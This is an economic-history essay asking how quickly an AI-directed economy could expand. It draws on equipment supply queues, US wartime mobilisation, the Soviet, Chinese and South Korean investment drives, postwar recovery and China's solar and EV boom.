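Suppliers have expanded more slowly than their customers. The four companies' spending rose 84% in a year, while TSMC's capital budget rose by about a third, from $40–41 billion in 2025 to $52–56 billion in 2026. GE Vernova's plans for 2030 imply that it is growing even more slowly. If the boom ended, these suppliers would be left with idle plants. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* forecasts that advanced chips will remain scarce for about three years.

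Supply delays have held back some investment. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The four companies also have less spare cash. They had $62 billion left after investment over the previous 12 months, 70% less than a year earlier, and three of them spent more in the latest quarter than they took in.

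Binder's central case puts half of GDP into investment, about 20 times the share the four companies spend. His planner would spread the money across many industries and order well ahead, while the companies all want the same few products at once. Their experience therefore exaggerates the problem. But it also suggests that high prices may not quickly produce new capacity, at least while suppliers expect the boom to end.

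### A critical path for one factory

A project's critical path is the sequence of dependent steps that takes the longest. Shortening a step outside that sequence doesn't bring the opening date forward.

Suppose a company wants to build an automated robot factory with its own gas power station. The following durations combine the cases above with some round numbers:

- Design and permits take 12 months.
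- The factory building takes seven months and the production lines two, as in Shanghai.
- A turbine arrives three years after the order, although making it takes only one year.
- A large transformer arrives after two and a half years, and making it also takes one.
- Installing and testing the power station takes nine months once the turbine arrives.
- When both the factory and its power are ready, three months of trials bring it to full output.

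The table counts months from the decision to build.

| Schedule | Factory ready | Power ready | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company orders equipment after getting permits | 21 | 57 | 60 |
| Company orders equipment on the first day | 21 | 45 | 48 |
| No queue for equipment | 21 | 21 | 24 |
| No queue and no wait for permits or design | 9 | 21 | 24 |
| No such wait, and equipment already in stock | 9 | 9 | 12 |

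In the first schedule, the finished factory stands idle for three years. Ordering the turbine on the first day saves a year, but the company risks paying for a turbine it can't use if it doesn't get its permits. Any competent manager with enough money could order early.

Eliminating the turbine queue saves another two years, but scheduling can do this for only a few factories, because moving one forward pushes the others back. Eliminating the wait for all of them requires building more turbine plants first. Even without a queue, a turbine takes a year to make, so removing permits and design time saves nothing further.

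Keeping standard turbines and transformers in stock saves the final year, but a planner would have to forecast demand well in advance and accept that some equipment might sit unused. Solar panels and batteries would remove the need for a turbine, but they would still need transformers, and the solar farm would take about a year to build.

These dates are optimistic because deliveries can be late. If a factory needs ten deliveries and each has an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. Spare parts and standard designs would help, since a planner could send a part meant for one site to another.

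The remaining 12 months consist of construction, installation and trials. Robots working day and night could shorten construction, but builders conventionally allow concrete about four weeks to reach its design strength, and engineers have to test the machines by running them.

Binder's estimate that doubling the electricity supply would take a little over four years already assumes something close to the last row of the table. If projects took two years, as they do when there is no queue but no equipment is in stock, his estimate would rise to almost six years.

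## How fast did economies convert to war production?

By the official figures, the United States nearly doubled its output between 1939 and 1944 with human managers and 1940s machines, and it devoted two-fifths of that output to the military. Its records also show how long each step of the conversion took and where the extra output came from.

The GDP figures in the table come from FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), an online copy of the official accounts. The military figures come from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*.

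| Year | Real GDP (1939 = 100) | Growth in the year | Military share of income | Combat aircraft | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Major naval vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 100 | 8.0% | 1% | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 109 | 8.8% | 2% | – | – | – |
| 1941 | 128 | 17.7% | 11% | – | – | – |
| 1942 | 152 | 18.9% | 31% | 24,900 | 27,000 | 1,854 |
| 1943 | 178 | 17.0% | 42% | 54,100 | 38,500 | 2,654 |
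| 1944 | 192 | 8.0% | 42% | 74,100 | 20,500 | 2,247 |

From 1940 to 1943, US GDP grew by an average of 18% a year, fast enough to double in 4.2 years. That matches the growth rate of the fully automated economy in Korinek and Suh's scenario where automation takes 20 years. But GDP fell slightly in 1945 and by 12% in 1946, and it did not pass its 1944 level until 1951.

### From the order to the finished bomber

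President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft in May 1940, as German armies overran France. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the United States lacked the capacity to make them. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants, reports that American factories made about twice that number in 1944 alone.

Most of the increase in US war production came late. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States had spent barely 5% of its defence total for 1940–45 and finished only one in 12 of its wartime aircraft, according to *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025). Mobilisation peaked in November 1943, three and a half years after Roosevelt's call for aircraft and 23 months after Pearl Harbor. The longer period better reflects how long the build-up took, because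 the orders of 1940 and 1941 paid for many of the plants that later produced in volume.

Government orders limited the production of cars, refrigerators and other durable goods from the summer of 1941 and later banned it. The last civilian cars left Detroit's assembly lines in February 1942. Tank production, much of it by car companies, rose from 900 in December 1941 to an average of 2,250 a month in 1942 and 3,200 a month in 1943. Chrysler had a head start because it had already opened a plant designed for tanks.

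Before Pearl Harbor, car executives resisted converting part of their plants, arguing that it would be more efficient to make cars at full speed and then switch completely. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model*, calls this argument self-serving but "not without logic". A busy factory already has its workers and managers in place and needs only new production lines, while the owners of a closed one must hire people first.

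Ford's Willow Run plant, near Detroit, took about three years to go from bare ground to full output, even though it was making a bomber that another company had already designed and flown. Ford began building the plant in the spring of 1941 to make the B-24, a heavy bomber. The first complete bomber came off the line in the autumn of 1942, but Ford didn't reach its planned rate of one an hour until 1944. Its engineers had made expensive steel dies to press parts in huge numbers, and they had to alter the dies whenever the air force changed the design. The plant also struggled to find and keep workers.

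Simpler projects went faster. After Japan cut off natural rubber supplies, a government committee chose a synthetic substitute in September 1942, and by May 1943 Standard Oil was running a plant that made one of the synthetic rubber's main ingredients. By 1944, synthetic rubber had made up for the lost supplies. Builders of the Big Inch oil pipeline won their contracts in July 1942 and had oil flowing by February 1943. Both projects used technology that companies had developed before the war.

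Ilzetzki finds that spending on aircraft factories and equipment became working floor space about nine months later. That fits Binder's assumption of an average six-month wait for buildings. But the nine months end when production starts. If automated factories took as long as Willow Run to reach full speed, that delay would be additional.

### How Washington rationed steel, copper and aluminium

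The government could order almost anything, but at first it couldn't decide who should get the materials. It began by rating contracts by importance and requiring manufacturers to finish the higher-rated ones first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how this system broke down. Officials could avoid blame for late deliveries by giving every contract the top rating, A-1, and contractors passed that rating on to their suppliers. Soon an A-1 rating allowed a firm to look for materials but didn't guarantee that it would get any. Officials split the rating into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and then added higher ones, up to AAA.

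In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board, under the former Sears executive Donald Nelson, to direct war production. Nelson soon agreed that the army and navy could place orders without the board's approval, because he had no staff who could check so many contracts. Under its Production Requirements Plan, the board then asked manufacturers for detailed reports on their contracts and stocks, so that it could decide how much each could buy of a long list of materials. The plan needed more officials than the board had, and in 1942 Time reported that red tape had strangled it.

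Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the board that September, replaced it with the Controlled Materials Plan. The new plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. It worked as follows:

- Government agencies, such as the navy and the office that supplied civilians, estimated how much of each metal they needed.
- The board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
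- Each agency cut its programme to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors.
- Contractors passed numbered ration tickets to their suppliers, who passed them on to the mills with their orders.
- Mills reported their shipments to the board, and anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

Makers of parts used in many different products applied directly to the board. The original scheme had seven agencies, and there were 14 by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943). The agencies always requested more material than was available. In one quarter they asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, more than the country expected to produce.

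Rationing three metals also limited demand for everything else, since an agency that got less steel had to order fewer engines and hire fewer workers. The value of finished munitions rose from about $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. The plan came too late to explain most of that rise, though historians have often credited it with winning the production war. The board announced the plan in November 1942, began trials in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July, four months before mobilisation peaked. Landon-Lane and Rockoff, who compare the mobilisation to the California gold rush, suggest that munitions were slow to arrive simply because factories take time to build, and that markets did much of the coordination.

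The timing supports their doubts about the plan, but markets were not free either. The government drafted workers into the army, froze many prices and wages, rationed consumer goods and owned many of the new factories. It also set aside some legal disputes. In December 1941 the Justice Department sued a group of oil and pipeline companies for up to $1.5 billion in penalties but quickly settled because the companies said they couldn't build new pipelines under that threat.

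An AI planner would easily process the reports that overwhelmed the War Production Board. It would still need a way to stop agencies and firms from exaggerating what they needed. Eberstadt's plan dealt with this by giving each agency a fixed total and letting it make its own cuts.

### Where the extra output came from

In 1939, 11.3% of the civilian labour force was unemployed and another 5.9% had emergency government jobs, such as planting trees, according to Rockoff. By 1944 unemployment was 1.2% and the emergency jobs were gone. The civilian labour force stayed at around 55 million, while the armed forces grew from 330,000 to 11.4 million. The number of people working or in uniform, excluding those in emergency jobs, therefore rose 43%, from about 46 million to 66 million. Just under half of the 20 million extra people had been unemployed or in emergency jobs. The rest were new to the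 labour force, many of them women.

The average working week in manufacturing also rose from about 38 hours to 45. If hours across the economy rose by about a tenth, half the percentage increase in manufacturing, the growth in official GDP between 1939 and 1944 divides roughly as follows.

| Source of growth | Share |
|---|---|
| People who had been unemployed or in emergency jobs | 25% |
| People new to the labour force | 30% |
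| Longer hours | 15% |
| More output per hour | 30% |

The last row combines the effects of new machines, better methods and the use of idle plant, which are hard to separate. Aircraft plants give some idea of how much harder factories could run. Ilzetzki compares the hours people worked with the hours they would have worked if every plant had kept its busiest shift going day and night. On this measure, the typical plant normally ran at about 35% of capacity and reached 52% at the end of 1942, before falling back. Binder's faster estimates have plants running day and night, well above this wartime peak, and would depend on robots to staff the nights.

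*From Plowshares to Swords* (Rockoff, 1995) finds that idle workers were an important source of growth before Pearl Harbor but a relatively small one afterwards. Unemployment averaged only 6% in 1941, yet GDP grew by another 50% over the next three years.

Output of raw materials grew at very different rates. By March 1944, steel mills were producing at 1.8 times their 1939 rate. Aluminium output rose 6.9-fold over the war and magnesium output 72-fold. As in Binder's model, the industries that started out small relative to what their new purpose required grew fastest. A government board of businessmen did not foresee this growth, reporting in 1939 that the country needed no new steel or aluminium capacity.

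Limiting consumption directed most of the extra output to the federal government, though it did not add to GDP. Federal purchases rose from 6.7% of GDP in 1939 to 44.6% in 1944, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Multiplying these shares by real GDP suggests that the federal government took about six-sevenths of the growth over those five years, and slightly more than all of it after 1941. In the official accounts, total consumption still rose by about 16% between 1939 and 1944, and consumption per person hardly changed after 1941, although Americans went without new cars and many other goods.

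Binder's planner relies on the same restraint. The United States sustained that restraint for about three years, during a war that most people supported, but Binder's first doubling would take at least four years.

### Did pressure make factories more productive?

Aircraft makers became more efficient during the war. From January 1942 to the peak of production, the number of aircraft they built rose about 3.5-fold, while working hours and floor space each rose only about 2.5-fold. Economists have long used such figures as evidence of learning by doing, in which producers improve with practice.

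The usual evidence that plants learned from practice is weak because the government gave more orders to plants that were already good. Plants with more experience would then look more productive even if they had learned nothing from it. Ilzetzki avoids this problem by using changes in military strategy. In August 1943, for example, the air force lost 60 of the 376 bombers it sent to raid Schweinfurt, beyond the range of its fighter escorts, which strengthened the case for more fighters. Fighter plants then received more orders for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. He therefore predicts each production line's orders from the output of the same type of aircraft at all other plants.

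Ethan Ilzetzki's study of US aircraft production in the Second World War found that when demand on a production line rose by 1%, its productivity rose by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was 60 to 100% larger in plants that were already running near capacity. Those plants replaced craft methods with assembly lines, subcontracted more work and did more to reduce absenteeism and quitting. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity".

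The result may not apply to a much larger boom, where it would imply that ten times the demand roughly doubles productivity. The method compares production lines with one another and removes anything that affected all of them in the same month, such as a national shortage of steel. It can show that a plant with more orders improved faster than its neighbour, but not how much productivity rose in the whole economy.

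In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Alexander Field (2023) finds that total factor productivity in manufacturing as a whole grew by 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941, then fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, a total loss of about 9%. The fall was steeper during the war itself, at 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. He blames the decline on sudden changes in what factories made, along with shortages, hoarding and stoppages.

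Plants could get better at making every product while manufacturing as a whole became less productive. Field imagines a war economy that makes only heavy bombers. It builds B-24s at steadily falling cost, stops to install new machine tools, and then switches to the larger B-29, whose cost starts much higher but also falls. Costs fall almost the whole time, but productivity may still be lower at the end than at the start, depending on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much, flew further and carried more, but no market tested whether it was worth the price. During the war, government statisticians assumed that munitions prices had not changed.

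Ilzetzki's own data have a similar problem. Aircraft industry productivity rose by about 35% if every aircraft counts equally, and by roughly 250% if output is measured by weight. The fall from 1941 to 1948 is more reliable than the wartime figures because manufacturers mostly made civilian goods in both years. Even so, some economists, including Robert Gordon, remain unconvinced.

In Binder's model, an AI-directed conversion would change what factories make at least as abruptly as the war did. His calculations include the wait for new buildings and equipment, but not the loss of productivity that Field's results suggest would occur while manufacturers learn to make unfamiliar goods. Field, however, thinks the wartime learning had little lasting value mainly because manufacturers soon stopped making bombers and tanks. Learning would have more lasting value in an economy that kept building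 robots and power stations.

### How much of the growth was real?

The official 92% increase in US GDP between 1939 and 1944 depends on how statisticians value weapons. An older official series gives 72%. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the war effort, gives 52% and argues that American production was no miracle for a country with so many advantages. Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, thought the official statisticians had made too little allowance for inflation. His revised estimate, which also leaves out soldiers' pay and supplies, is only 36%.

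At Kuznets's rate, output would take 11 years to double instead of a little over five. His lower figure also implies smaller gains in productivity. Civilian jobs, excluding emergency work, rose by about 19%. If hours per worker rose by a tenth, the extra work explains almost all of his 36% increase in output, and output per hour barely rose.

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, rejects the idea of wartime prosperity altogether. He argues that weapons are at best a means of protecting the economy, so producing them should not count toward its output. Excluding all military spending, output in 1944 was only about 5% higher than in 1939 and 12% lower than in 1941. It then rose 27% in 1946, when official GDP fell 12%.

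*Wartime Socialization of Investment* (Higgs, 2004) reports that private investors added $6.2 billion less capital in 1942–45 than wore out. Net government investment was $99.4 billion, but Higgs judges that most of it had little or no value beyond winning the war.

Physical counts, such as tonnes of aluminium and numbers of bombers, are better evidence than any version of GDP of how fast factories can change what they make, because they don't depend on the prices statisticians assign. Using them also makes it less tempting to treat a 72-fold rise in magnesium output as typical of a whole economy. Higgs is right that a bomber did nothing for an American household's standard of living, but that matters less when measuring the speed of conversion.

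### Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union, Japan and Britain shifted output to the military faster than the United States did, while Germany was slightly slower and Italy much slower. None of their economies grew as much as the American one during the shift. The table uses Harrison's figures for the two years in which each country's military share of income rose fastest. His American GDP figures come from an older series, which shows slower growth than the current one.

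| Country | Years | Rise in military share, percentage points | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1940–42 | 44 | −34% |
| Japan | 1942–44 | 43 | −4% |
| Britain | 1939–41 | 38 | +20% |
| United States | 1941–43 | 31–32 | +28% |
| Germany | 1939–41 | 29 | +7% |
| Italy | 1939–41 | 15 | −5% |

The Soviet Union made the fastest switch while losing a third of its output to the German invasion. It built about 4,800 tanks in the second half of 1941 and 24,400 in 1942. This required people to consume far less, though American and British aid helped. Poor countries under such an attack had usually collapsed, as Russia did in the First World War, because farmers stopped selling food to cities that had nothing to offer in return. The Soviet state forced farms to deliver food and used coercion, rationing and patriotism to keep the economy from collapsing.

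Harrison thinks an economy's ability to keep supplying its factories and cities under stress mattered more to mobilisation than detailed planning. Britain managed this despite its dependence on imported food and fuel, because it had good transport, an efficient administration and access to world trade, while Japan and Italy lost their imports. Detailed planning does not explain which countries mobilised most, since Soviet administration was chaotic in the worst months, when the shift to war production was fastest, and Japan became highly centralised but mobilised late.

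Germany's output of combat aircraft rose from 11,600 in 1942 to 34,100 in 1944. Scherner and Streb (2017), in *“armament miracle” during World War II*, used the annual audits of six German firms to test whether Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942, had caused a sudden acceleration. They found that the important decisions in the aircraft industry came before the war. In 1937 the government stopped paying producers their costs plus a profit and began to pay fixed prices, which gave them a reason to cut costs. In 1938 it told them to concentrate on a few types of aircraft. Output then rose steadily as producers gained practice and added capital.

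Harrison gives more weight to German firms' move from craft methods to mass production in 1942–43. The audits cover only aircraft, so both accounts could be right about different industries. In aircraft, at least, decisions that officials made in 1938 explain much of the production achieved in 1944.

The American government mostly paid aircraft makers their costs plus a fixed fee, a kind of contract that Germany had abandoned. This gave firms less reason to economise but removed the firms' risk of building a plant that no one would need after the war. The American method is probably better for a country that wants factories as soon as possible, while fixed prices are more useful once the factories are running.

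### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine has expanded its supply of small drones, which a pilot steers by live video, even faster since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. These drones were a minor product at the time. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it had bought more than 1.5 million of them in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. That would triple purchases in one year, compared with the 2.2-fold rise in American combat aircraft between 1942 and 1943.

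The comparison makes the growth in drones look more impressive than it was, because drones are small and cheap. At an illustrative price of $500 each, 4.5 million would cost a little over $2 billion, or roughly 1% of Ukraine's GDP. Small workshops can assemble them, and many of the motors, cameras and batteries come from China, where manufacturers already made these parts in huge numbers for other uses. Ukraine's purchases therefore grew much faster than the supply chain, which fits Epoch AI's finding that the war only slightly sped up the growth of world drone output.

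Robot production might follow the same pattern at first. A single country could multiply its output quickly by importing gearboxes and motors, until its demand became large compared with world production of these parts.

### What carries over to an economy that AI directs

The wartime government was the only customer for most of what the new factories made. It guaranteed to buy their output and often owned the plants. Field estimates that government-owned manufacturing capital rose from 8% of private manufacturing capital in 1941 to about half by 1944. An AI working for a state could use the same method to get today's turbine and transformer makers to expand, since many of them now fear being left with idle plants. An AI that only advised private firms could not offer such a guarantee, although high prices would persuade some manufacturers to expand. Rockoff's *Until it's Over, Over There*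 finds that the United States transformed its economy in 20 months during the First World War, mainly through financial incentives.

Most wartime projects also used known designs. Rockoff warns that, except for the Manhattan Project, they are poor evidence of how fast new technology could arrive. The history is therefore better evidence of how fast an economy could change once engineers have a reliable general-purpose robot than of how long they will take to design one. Even then, as Willow Run shows, getting from a working prototype to a working factory may take years.

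The United States owed much of its early speed to existing factories. Car companies had buildings, machine tools and experienced managers, and building a tank takes many of the same skills as building a lorry. An AI-directed economy could convert car plants to make robots in the same way. Conversion would help less in doubling the electricity supply, because no large civilian industry has plants that could easily switch to making power stations. Machinery, metals and vehicles are also a much smaller part of the American economy than in 1939, so there is less to convert for each dollar of GDP.

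The supply of workers limited the wartime boom more than anything else. Total working hours peaked in the summer of 1943, once nearly everyone who could work had a job, and GDP growth fell to 8% the following year. Cuts in munitions orders contributed to the slowdown, but output could not have kept growing at 18% a year without a large rise in productivity. Full automation would remove this limit, which is the best reason to think that an automated economy could keep growing after a wartime one has to stop.

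People also accept sacrifices in wartime because they expect them to be temporary. Rockoff thinks the political consensus during World War II was unique and doubts that governments could rely on it for other purposes. He reports an estimate that Americans spent about $29 billion on buildings and equipment for manufacturing during the war. That was roughly a sixth of one year's GDP, or only about 3% of GDP a year over five years. Most of the rest of the war spending went into weapons, supplies and soldiers' pay, which did not add to productive capacity.

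Binder's central case puts half of GDP into investment every year, mostly in capital used to make more capital. The United States has never tried anything like that, even in wartime. The war is good evidence that a government can redirect two-fifths of a large economy within about three years, but it does not show how fast the economy could have grown if that output had gone into new factories.

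## What happened when governments forced investment in peacetime?

Several governments have forced investment in peacetime, some of them for decades. They put extra output into steelworks, power stations and machine-tool plants, whereas wartime governments put most of theirs into weapons. The fastest peacetime drives doubled the economy in about seven years, but two of the drives led to famines that killed millions of people.

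### The Soviet five-year plans

Joseph Stalin's government began its first five-year plan in 1928. It set output targets for factories, forced peasants into collective farms and directed investment into heavy industry. The economist Abram Bergson estimated that gross investment rose from about an eighth of national output in 1928 to about a quarter in 1937.

Soviet heavy industry grew very fast between 1928 and 1940. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012), in *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?*, report that pig iron output rose 4.5-fold, electricity ninefold and machine tools 20-fold. Electricity output therefore doubled every 3.8 years on average, slightly faster than in Binder's central case for the United States. But the Soviet Union started with roughly a thousandth of the electricity that the United States generates now.

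The whole Soviet economy grew much more slowly. Robert Allen's *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution* puts GDP at 200.9 billion roubles in 1928 and 344.9 billion in 1939, in 1937 prices. That is growth of 5% a year, which would double output in 14 years.

Allen thinks this was a good performance for a poor country and that planning explains it. He built a model of the Soviet economy with about fifty equations and changed one policy at a time. He first changed the share of machinery, steel and other producer goods that went into making more producer goods, which was 7% in the 1920s and 23% in the mid-1930s. He then gave firms "soft budgets", which let them keep hiring to meet their targets even when an extra worker produced less than the wage. Finally, he added collective farming.

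| Simulated economy | GDP in 1939, billion roubles | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% reinvested, firms hire for profit | 240.6 | 1.7% |
| 23% reinvested, firms hire for profit | 290.3 | 3.4% |
| 23% reinvested, soft budgets | 348.3 | 5.1% |
| 23% reinvested, soft budgets, collective farms | 364.6 | 5.6% |

Using machines to make more machines doubled the growth rate in Allen's model, much as it does in Binder's. Soft budgets helped because Allen assumes that farms had far more workers than they needed, so even a wasteful factory job added to output. Collective farming added only 5% to GDP.

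### Would Russia have grown as fast without Stalin?

Cheremukhin, Golosov, Guriev and Tsyvinski reach a less favourable verdict than Allen because they disagree with him about what would have happened under other policies. They accept that the economy grew quickly, and their figure for growth in GDP per head, 80% in 12 years, is higher than his data imply.

They model an economy with two sectors, farming and everything else, and look for "wedges". A wedge is a gap that a well-functioning market would close, such as the gap between what a worker could earn in a factory and on a farm. They use Soviet data to work out which wedges would make a market economy produce the same results. They can then replace these with wedges from Tsarist Russia or Japan and simulate how the economy would have developed.

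The survey *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) summarises the model's results. Stalin's policies moved workers and capital into industry, but productivity fell below its Tsarist trend, by 10% in farming and 7% in manufacturing. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the Soviet economy did no better than an extension of the Tsarist trend, and much worse than it would have done with Japan's wedges and productivity. Guriev co-wrote both the model and the survey, so the survey is not independent support for these results.

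How well Stalin's economy did depends on which alternative one considers likely. Before 1928 the Soviet government had followed the New Economic Policy, which let peasants sell their crops in markets. If that policy had continued and productivity had grown by 0.5% a year, as under the Tsars, Stalin's economy would have caught up with it by the late 1930s. If productivity had grown by 2%, as in Japan at the time, Stalin's economy would have fallen far behind. Allen doubts that even the Tsarist trend could have lasted, because it relied on high wheat prices that collapsed between the wars. This is a strong objection to extending the Tsarist trend, but it is less relevant to the comparison with Japan.

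Both sides agree that moving people off farms mattered. In 1928, 87% of workers were in farming and produced 48% of GDP, so the average worker elsewhere produced about seven times as much as the average farm worker. If those averages held for people who moved, moving 10% of the workforce off farms would raise GDP by 34%. The potential gain is quite uncertain, however, because the 2012 slides by Cheremukhin and colleagues put the farm share of the workforce at only 74%, which would reduce the gain to about 14%.

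The published version of their study, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2017), also finds no evidence that Soviet growth was driven by a "Big Push", in which many industries expand together and each makes the others profitable. If a Big Push had been important, a central planner would have had a large advantage over separate investors.

The Soviet investment drive caused enormous suffering. Historians' estimates of deaths in the famine of 1932–33 range from 5 million to 10.8 million, according to Zhuravskaya and colleagues. Ukraine lost the most people, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. Across Stalin's rule, the state executed about a million people for political reasons and deported at least 5.8 million, including 2.5 million better-off peasants and their families. Allen calculates that the country had about as much food per head in 1932 as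 in 1929, when there was no famine, and blames the deaths on how the government distributed the food. By his figures, collective farming also added almost nothing to economic growth.

### How the Great Leap Forward destroyed output

China's government launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, aiming to overtake British industry within 15 years. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) reports that the government raised accumulation, the share of national income that went into new capital and inventories, from 24.9% in 1957 to 43.8% in 1959. In 1958 the government recruited 16.4 million rural people to work in cities, about twice the industrial workforce of the year before.

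China's government thought it could spare farm workers because it expected collective farming to produce far more food. Local officials then competed to report implausibly large harvests. The official estimate for 1958 was 375 million tonnes of grain, up from 195 million in 1957. Statisticians later cut the 1958 figure to 200 million.

The government acted on the false figure. Farms lost 38 million workers in a year, and by 1959 they were planting grain on 13% less land. The state took 64 million tonnes of grain from them in 1959, up from 46 million in 1957, and nearly doubled its grain exports. The harvest fell by 15% in 1959 and 16% in 1960, partly because hungry peasants were too weak to plant and reap. The harvest did not exceed its 1957 level until 1966. Steel output more than tripled by 1960, though much of the metal from village furnaces was of poor quality. Output then fell almost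 to its original level.

The 2005 version of Li and Yang's *The Great Leap Forward* attributes 61% of the fall in grain output to moving resources out of farming and taking too much grain from farmers. The 2001 version put the share above 80%, so the exact figure depends on the method. Their model also shows how a planner could cause such a collapse without miscalculating. The planner expects collective farms to raise productivity by 40%, and moves workers and sets grain deliveries accordingly. Productivity actually falls by 5%, and hunger then reduces the next harvest. A more intelligent planner that believed the same reports would have made the same choices.

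Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's Great Famine. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculate that the countryside as a whole still had almost three times the food needed to prevent mass death. They also find that more people died in regions that grew more food per head, the opposite of what one would expect if poor harvests alone had caused the famine.

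Rigid quotas can explain this. Suppose one region normally grows 400 kilograms of grain per person and another 300, and planners set quotas of 200 and 100 in advance to leave 200 in each. If both harvests fall by 30%, to 280 and 210, the richer region keeps only 80 kilograms per person and the poorer one 110. If people need 90 to survive, the richer region starves, even though the average across the two regions is 95. Meng and colleagues estimate that quotas of this kind caused 32 to 43% of the deaths.

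Officials also had reasons to hide the problem. Kung and Chen (2011) found that provincial leaders who were only alternate members of the party's Central Committee took more excess grain than full members, and attributed the difference to career ambition. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) found that the central government, misled by inflated reports, organised no systematic relief until two years after the famine began.

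### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

South Korea's drive, which also had military motives, worked much better. President Park Chung-hee feared that American troops would leave while North Korea was arming. In January 1973 his government began to promote six industries: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It used subsidised "policy loans", which made up half of all domestic credit and carried interest rates about five percentage points below those on ordinary loans (Lane 2025, *Manufacturing Revolutions*). Foreign lenders had been sceptical. The World Bank had helped to block a steel mill in 1969 because it thought Korea had no comparative advantage in steel.

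Lane uses data from 1967 to 1986 to compare the promoted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before and after 1973. The two groups had grown at similar rates before 1973, which makes it more likely that the policy caused the later difference. He also checks the results against the same industries in other countries.

Output in the promoted industries grew by over 100% more than in the others, and output per worker by over 15% more. The promoted industries were also ten percentage points more likely to become internationally competitive. Firms that bought their products also expanded, and Lane finds no sign that the drive took investment away from other manufacturers. The gains lasted beyond 1979, when Park's assassination led to the end of the policy.

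These figures compare industries with each other, so they can't show how much the drive added to GDP. The government also chose industries it expected to respond well, so pushing every industry that makes capital at once, as Binder's planner does, might produce smaller gains.

Korean planners had information that Mao's planners lacked. They modelled parts of the programme on a Japanese plan from 1958, so they knew the industries could work in a similar country. They also expected firms to export goods such as ships, and sales to foreign buyers were harder to fake than output figures in official reports.

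Most of the extra output in Lane's study came from more workers, machines and materials. If output doubles relative to other industries while output per worker rises by 15%, employment must rise by about 75%. The economist Alwyn Young found a similar pattern in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), his study of East Asian growth. South Korea's output outside farming grew by 10.3% a year from 1966 to 1990, but total factor productivity grew by only 1.7% a year. More capital, more workers and better education accounted for the rest.

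### Recovery in West Germany and Japan

West Germany and Japan also grew quickly after the Second World War, though their governments used less compulsion. West German industry had at least as much capital in 1948 as in 1936, despite the bombing, and about eight million Germans expelled from further east had arrived by 1950. Many factories needed little more than coal, transport and a currency that people trusted. The government relied mainly on markets, but in 1952 it made businesses lend a billion marks to coal, steel, power and other industries that were holding back the rest. Unemployment fell from 11% in 1950 to just over 1% in 1960, and growth then slowed.

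Japan had regained its pre-war output by the mid-1950s, so recovery can't explain why it then grew at 9 or 10% a year until 1973. Japanese firms were investing a rising share of output in foreign technology, while young people left the farms to work for them. In 1960 the government promised to double national income within ten years, and it doubled in about seven.

### China's solar panels, batteries and electric cars

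China's recent manufacturing expansion shows that a few industries can grow much faster than the rest of the economy. Central and local governments gave manufacturers cheap land and loans and subsidised buyers. Output of solar panels rose from about 125 gigawatts in 2020 to 588 in 2024, doubling every 21 months. Production of electric and plug-in hybrid cars rose from 1.4 million to 12.9 million in the same four years, doubling every 15 months. Output of lithium batteries grew 3.6-fold between 2021 and 2024.

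GDP grew by only about 5% a year over this period. One reason is that the new products often replaced older ones. China's total production of motor vehicles, including petrol ones, rose by only about a quarter. Another reason is that manufacturers built too much capacity. By 2024 their factories could make about twice as many solar panels as the world was installing, prices had collapsed and many firms were losing money. A planner with better forecasts might have avoided the surplus. The same factories would have been useful in an economy that needed far more electricity.

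China's electricity supply is a closer comparison with Binder's model. With human managers and builders, it nearly doubled in five years, from 1,650 terawatt-hours in 2002 to 3,280 in 2007. Binder gives the United States about the same time to double its supply. However, the United States would have to add about 4,400 terawatt-hours, and China, with about four times as many people, took about nine years, from 2015 to 2024, to add nearly that much.

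### The record so far

The table lists these cases. The Soviet growth peak comes from Angus Maddison's historical estimates, and the Great Leap figures come from An and colleagues and official Chinese accounts. The other figures are rounded from national accounts.

| Country and period | Investment share of output | Fastest single year | Years to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1928–39 | 13% to 26% | 15% (1935) | 14, at the average rate |
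| China, Great Leap, 1958–61 | 25% to 44% | 21% (1958), then −27% (1961) | 14, from 1957 |
| West Germany, 1950–60 | 19% to 24% | 12% (1955) | 9 |
| Japan, 1955–73 | 20% to 36% | 13% (1960) | 7 |
| South Korea, 1973–79 | 22% to 35% | 15% (1973) | 7 |
| China, 1991–2011 | 35% to 47% | 14% (1992 and 2007) | 7 |

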